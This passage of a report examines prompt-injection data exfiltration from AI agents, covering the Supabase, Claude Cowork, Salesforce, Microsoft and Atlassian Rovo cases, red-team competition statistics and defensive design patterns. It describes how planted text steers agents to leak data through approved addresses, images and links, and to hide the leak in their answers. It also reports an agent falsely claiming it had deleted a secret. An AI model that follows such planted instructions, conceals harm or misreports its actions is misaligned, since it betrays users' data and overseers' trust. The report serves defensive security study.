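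Supabase's reply lists the three elements differently, as a model that interprets instructions, tools it can call by itself, and access to private data. Almost any agent that works with a company's data fits that description. Willison's version is more helpful because it identifies parts a developer can remove while keeping the agent.

### Supabase's reply

In Supabase's September 2025 reply, the author recalls first wanting to dispute the setup, which no security team would have approved. But many people who build apps with AI have no security team and work directly on the production database, which holds real customers' data. Supabase therefore accepted that the risk was real for its users. It added that the same risk exists wherever a language model can make repeated calls to a database or another tool.

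Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant. Its server wraps query results in a warning not to follow any commands they contain. The company tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with using other models to detect dangerous text. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it."

Testing on weaker models is sensible, but passing shows only that the warnings worked against the attacks in the test. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

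The reply's main recommendation was never to connect an agent directly to production data. Developers should instead use a separate development database or a copy with disguised records. This removes private data from the trifecta, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction has nothing valuable to reveal. However, the agent can't help find faults that appear only with live data, and a disguised copy is safe only if nobody can work out whom the records describe.

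Supabase also advised developers to approve each tool call by hand, but warned that people tire of this and that part of a request may be off the screen. In the demonstration, a developer who read the first query carefully would have seen that it was unrelated to listing tickets. For companies that run the whole system, including the model, Supabase suggested a design that separates reading untrusted text from taking actions.

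### What read-only access closes

In read-only mode, the server runs the agent's queries as a database user that can't write. The database enforces this limit, so it holds even if text in a ticket leads the model to attempt a write. The mode also disables other tools that make changes, such as those for creating projects and deploying code, according to the notes Supabase published with the server's source code.

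Read-only mode would have stopped the attack as General Analysis demonstrated it. The agent could still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have copied them into the ticket, so the attacker wouldn't have seen them. Read-only mode also prevents the agent from deleting or altering records through this server.

This mode does not limit what the agent can read, so the private rows can still end up in the text the model processes and in its answer to the developer. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in this mode, and Willison sees "enormous risk" in it.

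The remaining danger depends on the agent's other tools. Willison notes that any tool that makes web requests, loads images or offers the user a link can send data to an attacker. If the developer has connected such a tool, the agent again has all three parts of the trifecta, and Supabase's read-only setting doesn't affect that tool. Gaire and colleagues write that with a read-only or narrower credential the agent could at worst have read some data, but this is true only if the agent has no other way to send that data out.

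In read-only mode, a ticket can still mislead the agent into giving the developer a false summary, which the developer may then act on. The mode also makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer create tables or correct records. Developers who want that help will be tempted to switch the mode off.

Another option is to restrict which data the agent can read. Supabase lets developers limit the server to one project, but the tickets and tokens were in the same project, so this would not have prevented the leak. Giving the agent only the support worker's rights would have protected the tokens, even though the agent could still have written to tickets. Other customers' tickets would have remained at risk, because a support worker can read them.

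In its reply, Supabase promised access tokens with narrower permissions, a setting to lock down riskier functions in production, and an MCP server that follows a project's existing row-level security rules. Almost a year later, in August 2026, Supabase (2026) began offering the narrower tokens to a small group of users, but the tokens did not yet work with the MCP server. By November, Supabase was telling developers in its documentation to limit the token to one project and to the permissions their tools need when they connect the server to automated jobs.

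Supabase also introduced a way for large customers to manage Claude's access centrally. Supabase (2026) says that each employee's access covers only the projects and permissions they already have. This prevents an agent from exceeding its user's rights, but if a developer may read the private table, their agent can still be given that right too.

### Defaults and warnings in late 2026

Read-only access and the limit to one project are still optional. In July 2025, the documentation gave a sample configuration with both switched on, according to the passage Willison quotes. The sample address in the November 2026 documentation sets neither, although the page has a panel for adding them. Supabase warns there that if a developer doesn't select a project, the server can reach all of them. Most groups of tools are also on by default, including the one that runs SQL.

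This is a poor default, since Supabase recommends both limits. A developer who copies the sample address without opening the panel gets an agent with more access than most tasks require.

Supabase has added a confirmation step for destructive SQL, which works if the developer's software supports it. The demonstration's two queries only read a table and added a row, so this step might not have caught them. Developers can also turn it off, and some programs answer confirmation requests automatically. Supabase describes confirmations as "a guardrail, not a guarantee" of human review.

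In May 2026, Supabase still told developers not to connect the server to production. By November, it allowed this when a task required evidence from the live system, provided that the developer selected one project, turned on read-only mode, restricted the tools and used the narrowest query that could answer the question.

Supabase's new advice is more realistic about how people work, and a developer who follows it is much safer than the one in the demonstration. When a monitoring agent runs unattended, nobody can approve each query, so the advice is to approve only read-only tools in advance and have the agent stop and report instead of making changes. The agent may still read private records and text written by strangers, so its safety depends on where it can send the report and what other tools it has.

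## Claude Cowork and the files that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, came out in January 2026 with an allowlist, the usual way to limit where an agent can send data. Two days later, a security company showed that an attacker could still get a user's files out through an allowed address that belonged to Anthropic.

### The opening that Cowork needed

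Cowork works on files in a folder the user selects. Anthropic designed it around a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on the user's desktop. Programs in the VM can reach only two folders on the user's computer, the selected folder and one that holds Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store and never enter the VM, so Cowork had secret isolation, as Managed Agents does. Anthropic wanted a strict boundary because it did not expect office workers to judge whether a technical command was safe.

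The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't run without it. The same API accepts file uploads from anyone with an account.

In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the files through because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated.

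Hiding the user's keys made no difference, because the attacker supplied the key needed for the upload.

Anthropic does not name the outsider who reported the flaw, but its account matches a demonstration by PromptArmor, a company that studies security risks in AI products. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of real estate documents and uploads a guide found online. Cowork then sends a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account, without anyone having to approve a step. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, but reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, also sent out customer records in a different scenario. It gives no success rate for either model, so the tests show that the attack could work but not how often.

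### An earlier warning

Anthropic lists the case among the risks it "missed", but security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same way to get data out in October 2025, before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes it in the tool that lets Claude run code during an ordinary chat. The attack needed network access, which was on by default in some subscription plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

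TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first called Rehberger's finding a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. The company advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Anthropic later accepted that researchers should report such flaws to its security program.

The label matters because it implies a particular fix. If the model is at fault, the company can train it to resist such instructions, but files can still leave through the approved address in the meantime. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when Cowork came out. It also repeats Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions. Even an attentive user might notice an upload only after it had finished.

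By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk in Cowork and was updating the VM, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

### What an approved address permits

Anthropic now calls each allowlist entry a "capability grant" because it gives the agent, and anyone who can steer the agent, access to every function at that address. In Cowork, the entry that let Claude answer the user also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

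A short allowlist can therefore still be unsafe. Whoever writes it needs to know what each service does with the data it receives and who can collect that data afterwards. Either can change if the service adds a function after the company has approved the address.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the VM, that inspects traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for that session. A request with an attacker's key fails, so instructions in a planted file can no longer make Claude use the attacker's account. Hardy's capabilities would have protected the billing file in a similar way, by tying write permission to a particular file.

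The proxy has to be in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. On the servers, the theft looked like an ordinary customer uploading files to their own account. Only the VM had information showing that the request came from someone else's Cowork session.

The check runs inside the VM, so an agent that gained full control of the VM might be able to interfere with it. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover. But the attack in this case used only the functions Claude normally had, so the check does not have to withstand a takeover to stop that attack.

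Other companies can't easily apply the same fix to every address on their lists. Anthropic runs both the agent and the service, so it can issue a token and recognize it later. A company that lets its agent contact someone else's file-sharing service has to find out how that service identifies accounts, then block all accounts but its own. If the service offers no way to do this, the company has to accept the risk or block the service.

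Anthropic also concludes that developers should be wary of components they build themselves, since its own proxy failed while widely used isolation software held. This advice is sensible but does not quite fit the case, because the proxy enforced its rule correctly. A better-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through.

### When the user gives the instruction

Anthropic compares the Cowork case with its February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code, its coding agent, sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee who ran Claude Code had received an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and contained a prompt to paste. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% rate applies only to that prompt.

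| | Cowork case | February exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction came from | Hidden text in a file | The user |
| What left | Documents in the user's folder | Cloud credentials |
| Where it went | An approved address | An outside address |
| Effect of secret isolation | None | Would have protected the credentials |
| Effect of an allowlist | Did not stop the upload | Would have blocked the address, unless it was on the list |

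Secret isolation fits the exercise because an agent doesn't need to read credentials to use them. It doesn't suit the documents in Cowork, which the user wants Claude to read. Even in the exercise, isolation wouldn't have protected the employee's other files. Anthropic therefore recommends blocking unapproved destinations as well as keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.

Anthropic says that in both cases the model's own defenses had nothing unusual to catch. This is convincing for the exercise, where Anthropic thinks a human contractor would also have followed the instruction. It is less convincing for Cowork, because hidden text in a document that tells an agent to upload other files with an unfamiliar key is unusual, and a model or filter might well notice it.

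After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat service. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Logs full of permitted calls

An investigator would find little evidence of such an attack afterwards, because every call in it is authorized. In the Cowork case, the proxy's log would show traffic to an approved address, and the logs on Anthropic's servers would show a customer uploading files.

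The user's employer had even less information. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's VM because the isolation that contains the agent also keeps other programs out. Anthropic realized this when corporate security teams asked about it. Administrators can now retrieve event logs after the fact, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

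A more useful log would record which account received each upload. That would have exposed the Cowork attack to anyone who knew which accounts to expect. It is much harder to record why the agent made a call, because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model together.

Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it. A small, fast model can do this. The check slows the agent down and misses some attacks, but it happens early enough to prevent the leak.

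### The Silent Egress experiments

Users may not notice anything wrong either. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent leaks data while giving its user a normal answer. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an assistant that automatically loads a preview of any web page the user mentions. The preview includes the page's title and description, so an attacker's text can reach the model even if the user never sees it.

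The assistant ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send secret data to a server the researchers controlled. The researchers tested the instruction in each of four parts of the page, with and without a redirect from another address, and worded it to have the agent send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

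Data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer showed no sign of the leak. A safety check of the answers alone would therefore have missed nearly all of the leaks, while a record of network traffic revealed them.

Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. The agent sent something in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. Splitting the secret also made the attack harder to detect from a single request, since the first request contained recognizable secret data in 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when the secret was sent whole. Lan and colleagues report that the first three requests together contained such data in only 15.8% of runs. By their definition, this figure can't be lower than the one for the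 first request alone, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

They then tried several defenses against the version of the attack that had always worked, with 30 runs for each:

- Marking web content as untrusted made no difference, and data still got out every time.
- Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the rate to 66.7%.
- Using both reduced it to 56.7%, only three fewer leaks than with the instruction alone, which could be chance.
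- An allowlist stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the data in every run.

The allowlist worked because the researchers chose an attacker's address that was not on it. In the Cowork attack, the address was on the allowlist, so the same defense would not have stopped it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also exploit weaknesses in trusted sites.

Filters that examined the content of requests also stopped every leak, but these results are hard to interpret. With one filter the agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs, and with another it never tried. A filter that examines a request after the model has written it should not affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious requests because of the monitoring, but they do not explain how it would have known about the filter. Some other difference between the runs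 may be responsible.

The 88.1% is also not an estimate for commercial agents, because Lan and colleagues tested only one small model. They call the figure a lower bound because their attacks were simple, but they also made the attacks easier by placing the secret directly in the text the model read and giving the model few instructions. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but attack success rates for current models are better evidence. Secret isolation would have kept the key in this test out of the model's text, but it would not have protected private messages or documents in the same place.

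### Similar exits at Salesforce, Microsoft and Atlassian

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records, has had several leaks of this type. In 2025, the security company Noma found that outsiders could put instructions for the agent into a web form for sales inquiries. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that data could leave through a web domain whose registration had expired but which was still on Salesforce's allowlist. The entry had become dangerous without any change to the list, because an attacker could acquire the domain. Within six weeks of Noma's report, Salesforce stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*.

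A year later, another security company, Zenity, got around Salesforce's control on untrusted addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, called SalesBleed, which began with the same kind of form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the inquiry, it could look up other customers' records and send out details such as company names and deal sizes. The attacker never logged in to Salesforce or stole a credential, and the employee did not have to click anything.

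The data left when software automatically loaded an image or generated a link preview. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the agent could tell the employee it had blocked the content after the data had left. The agent could also post misleading messages in a company's Slack without asking the user or making clear who had initiated them.

Zenity reported the flaw to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published its findings on 24 September. Salesforce had fixed the address filter by 19 August, and by 21 September it also required users to confirm the agent's Slack messages by default. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

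Zenity warns that the same leak can occur wherever an agent reads outsiders' text, can reach sensitive data and displays links or images. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, with data leaving when the agent's answer is displayed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies patched the flaws. In May 2026, Willison described a Microsoft case in which images in an agent's messages could leak links that let anyone who had them download a user's files. As with Meta's reset links, hiding existing passwords would not help, because the system creates a new credential during the attack. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more ways for an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything.

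Security companies found most of these flaws by looking for them, and many of them sell protection against such flaws. Their reports are good evidence that the flaws are common, but not of how often attackers exploit them.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products for managing projects and documents. A planted document could make Rovo use its tool for opening web pages to send project tickets and internal documents to an attacker's website. The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organization, because that setting did not disable the page-opening tool. A user who reopened the chat later would see only the help they had asked for.

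PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report and opened a case, but by PromptArmor's account it did not reply to follow-up messages for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Rovo also displayed images linked in its answers, which PromptArmor identifies as a second way for data to leave, so fixing the page-opening tool alone would not be enough.

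## Red-team tests of agents: what they measure and what they miss

Demonstrations like the ones against Cowork and Rovo show that an attack can work, but usually not how often. In red-team tests, people or programs play the attacker against an agent, and the testers can measure how often the attacks succeed.

### How testers score an attack

To score attacks, testers need a scenario, a forbidden outcome, an attacker and a count of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario where a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. A program checks the assistant's tool calls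 for the forbidden action, and a second judge scores the final answer against written criteria.

The assistant may mark emails as read, so the harm in this scenario comes from an authorized action.

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but testers count attempts differently. Some count every try, while others count a whole session as one attempt, even though the attacker may try many times in it. This makes rates from different tests hard to compare.

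### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario it was tested on.

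The table gives success rates as a share of user sessions. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads.

| Forbidden outcome | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
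| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Attempts to cause leaks and attempts to cause prohibited actions succeeded about equally often overall. For leaks, planted text, the method in the Supabase demonstration, succeeded almost four times as often as the direct approach that the Instagram hackers used. For prohibited actions, it succeeded almost nine times as often. This is not a controlled comparison, because participants could choose what to attack and how, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

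The success rate also depends heavily on the denominator. It is 12.7% of sessions overall, but about 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million).

The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% after ten. The test was severe because every attack had already worked at least once. The selected attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which developers now use to test new models.

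### The 2026 results on planted text

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second Gray Swan competition in March 2026. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. All the attacks used planted text. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

The main breakdown is by type of agent rather than type of harm. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents.

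In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer concealed it, which lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action only about 24% of the time, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. If the harm is a leak, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because the data has left whether or not the user finds out. An answer that reveals the attack at least gives the user a chance to respond.

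Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. However, each attempt ended after one agent turn, so participants could not build up to the goal over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks only.

Successful attacks often worked on other models too. In a later test, 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One participant's template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a company uses several models as a precaution, the same attack may therefore work on more than one of them.

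Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest with large prizes. Participants in that contest attack agents in the software that companies use to run them. The results should reveal more about protections outside the model, which tests with simulated tools largely leave out.

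### Why the number of attempts matters

Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as in the Meta example. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Anthropic reports that attackers on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt to the model's responses. If each of the 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, attackers would succeed in about 9.5% of cases. The reported rate is lower, even though adapting should help the attacker.

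Rounding could explain the whole difference. A rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would give 5.4%.

Another likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenarios, and the agent is completely safe in 920 of them. In each of the other 80, each attempt has a 1 in 80 chance of success. A single attempt at every scenario produces one success on average, or 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each, attacks have succeeded in about 57 of the 80 weak scenarios, which is 5.7% of the total. Further attempts cannot raise the figure above 8%, whereas the formula for independent attempts approaches 100%.

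Results for earlier models support this explanation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan benchmark figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.6. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
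| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 | 9.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between 63% and 99% is far too large to be explained by rounding. The 2026 competition shows the same unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect about seven scenarios with no successful attempts, but there were 24. Participants did not divide their attempts evenly, which probably explains part of the difference, but some scenarios must also have been much harder than others.

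An average attack success rate can mislead a company about its own agent. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, the same kind of attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Results for newer models

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. These results go out of date within months. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 but higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, the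 same pattern as in the 2025 competition.

All of these figures are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, and may not hold for those models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Fable 5.2 card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the card has a section on prompt injection in agents. A company choosing a model should start with the newest card and look for results that match its own use and state the number of attempts and the safeguards.

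### Agents that leaked emails on request

Competition organizers decide in advance what counts as a violation, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a more open method in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

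One agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, with their senders and subjects. Most of the emails had nothing to do with that person. When the person asked for the contents, the agent also handed over the text of nine unrelated emails.

Another agent managed a mailbox where the researchers had put a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number.

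Both agents were confused deputies. The second case also shows why a list of forbidden facts is not enough, since the agent recognized the number as sensitive when someone named it but not when it was part of an email. Checking the requester's identity before opening the mailbox would have prevented both leaks.

The agents also did damage without leaking anything. One agreed to delete an email containing someone's secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to set the program up again, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have recorded a successful deletion.

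Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. The agents were early prototypes with very few restrictions, but they refused some harmful requests, including one to help fake an email's sender. The study gives no success rate to compare with those from the competitions, but the researchers found leaks that looked like ordinary office work, which a test with a narrow list of violations could easily miss.

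### Leaks that the judges cannot see

Three dangers remain when an agent never sees a key: data sent to a stranger, harmful actions, and inference. The Gray Swan competitions count violations that a judge can find in the agent's actions or answers, which works for the first two dangers but not for inference.

In the 1979 example, the asker worked out Dodd's salary by subtraction, so a judge looking for it in the database's answers would not find it, and the test would record an attack success rate of zero.

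Longer sessions alone would not solve this. The 2025 competition allowed attacks over several turns, but each attack still had to end in a visible violation. The 2026 competition allowed only one turn, which is too few for most attacks by inference. Neither competition was designed to measure this kind of leak, so their low rates are not evidence that it doesn't happen.

To measure inference, testers have to score what the attacker knows at the end. Cohen and Nissim did this for Diffix, and Patil and colleagues did it for agents with separate tables. To test a single agent this way, testers could give the attacker a fixed number of permitted questions, then ask the attacker for the protected fact. They would also need to know how often someone could guess the fact without questioning the agent. The critics' main objection to the Census Bureau's figures concerned this baseline.

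A useful result would be a curve showing how the attacker's accuracy rises with the number of questions. If 20 questions are enough to identify one person, a limit of 1,000 questions a day offers no protection, however well the agent resists prompt injection.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much useful work an agent fails to do because it is cautious, so testers should report how many harmless tasks it completes, as Patil and colleagues did.

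### Is a low success rate enough?

There is strong evidence of real progress. The attack success rate after 100 attempts was 63% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 5% to 6% against Opus 4.7. The benchmarks may not have been identical, but a different selection of attacks is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop. Google's models also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop may be because nobody had designed attacks for the newer model.

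Many real attackers also can't make 100 adaptive attempts. Someone who plants text in a support ticket may never see how the agent responded, and repeated failures could attract attention. For an attacker with one blind attempt, a 4.7% success rate means about 1 chance in 21, while 0.1% means 1 in 1,000.

But an attacker can target many agents instead of trying the same one repeatedly. If someone emails 10,000 people whose agents each have a 0.1% chance of following the planted text, ten attacks will succeed on average. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker may not care whose data comes back. In the 2026 competition, the number of successes against each model, even the most resistant ones, also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

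The damage an attack could do matters as much as how often attacks succeed. Anthropic observes that better safeguards have made failures less likely, but that a failure could now do more damage because agents have more access and ability. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but each success does ten times the damage, the expected loss doesn't change.

Both competitions also found only a weak relationship between a model's capability, measured by its score on a difficult science test, and its resistance to attack. In 2026, the correlation was −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a developer trains its models matters more than capability.

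An attack success rate of 0.1% may be good enough for an agent that can issue refunds of up to $20, since the company can absorb an occasional loss, but not for one that can send out every customer's medical records, because one success may be irreversible. Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its models as safe, says protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and should not be the only defense.

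### What is known about criminal use

Success rates from competitions do not show how often criminals attack agents, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their results that way.

The crimes described so far involved simpler methods than planted text. The Drift intruders stole access tokens, and the Instagram hackers apparently needed only to exploit a missing address check. Researchers demonstrated the leaks through planted text at Supabase and Salesforce, and no criminal use of them is publicly known.

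One explanation for the lack of known cases is that criminals don't need to plant instructions for agents while stolen tokens and missing checks still work. If so, secret isolation may make prompt injection more attractive by closing off an easier method. Another explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks, since the agent's answer and log may both look normal. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, particularly at companies that don't record where their agents send data.

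## Designs that limit what results and actions can do

Developers can build an agent so that fooling its model achieves little, instead of trying to make the model harder to fool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

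### A database agent that never reads the answers

One of their ten case studies is an agent that answers questions about a company's databases, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. In the simplest design, the model writes an SQL query, reads the returned rows, and then changes the query or writes Python code to analyze the data. Anyone who can put text in the database can try to give the model instructions.

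In a safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs both and shows the output to the user. The model never sees the data, so text planted in the data can't steer it. This would have stopped the Supabase attack, because the developer would have seen the attacker's ticket but the agent would not.

The researchers acknowledge that the agent can no longer judge whether the data answers the question, or try again if it doesn't. It can still write a single query and chart the results, so simple questions work as before. But it won't notice if, for example, half the sales figures are missing.

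The design protects much less against the person asking the questions, who can still draw conclusions from the results. One of the paper's sample requests is for the distribution of salaries in a department, which could expose individual salaries if the department is small. The tracker attacks of 1979 would also still work, since the asker subtracts one result from another after receiving them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running the Python code in a sandbox as well, but acknowledge that information can still leak through the analysis and the charts. The database therefore needs access rules for each user and, if it releases totals, a control such as differential privacy.

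The paper describes six patterns, most of which leave an attacker some influence:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the attacker can only plant text in the data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any results | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
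| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The text or values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | The values that the program handles |
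| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model reads the results | The choice of the first action |

### Labels that follow the data

Many office tasks, such as summarizing emails, require a model to read untrusted text. Information-flow control allows this but labels each piece of data to show whether its origin is trusted and who may read it. Software outside the model updates the labels when the agent combines data and checks them before each action.

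If an agent combines a document that Ann, Bo and Cy may read with one that Bo, Cy and Dee may read, only Bo and Cy may read the result. If either document is untrusted, the result is untrusted too. Rules could then stop the agent from emailing the result to Ann, or from paying money into an account whose number came from an untrusted email. These rules hold even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that an attacker's prompt or a model's mistake can cause anything that a user's prompt can.

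The strictest goal of information-flow control is noninterference, which means that what outsiders see does not depend on the secret. For example, a researcher might ask a hospital how many of its patients have diabetes. If the records are secret, noninterference requires the hospital to give the same answer whether the true number is 40 or 400, so the answer is useless.

To give a useful answer, the hospital needs a deliberate exception, called declassification. It might let researchers see counts but not individual records. The labels can ensure that nothing else gets out, but they can't show whether the exception itself is safe. An exception for average salaries, for example, would still reveal Dodd's salary, because she is the only person in her group. Whoever writes the exception faces the same problem as the designers of statistical databases.

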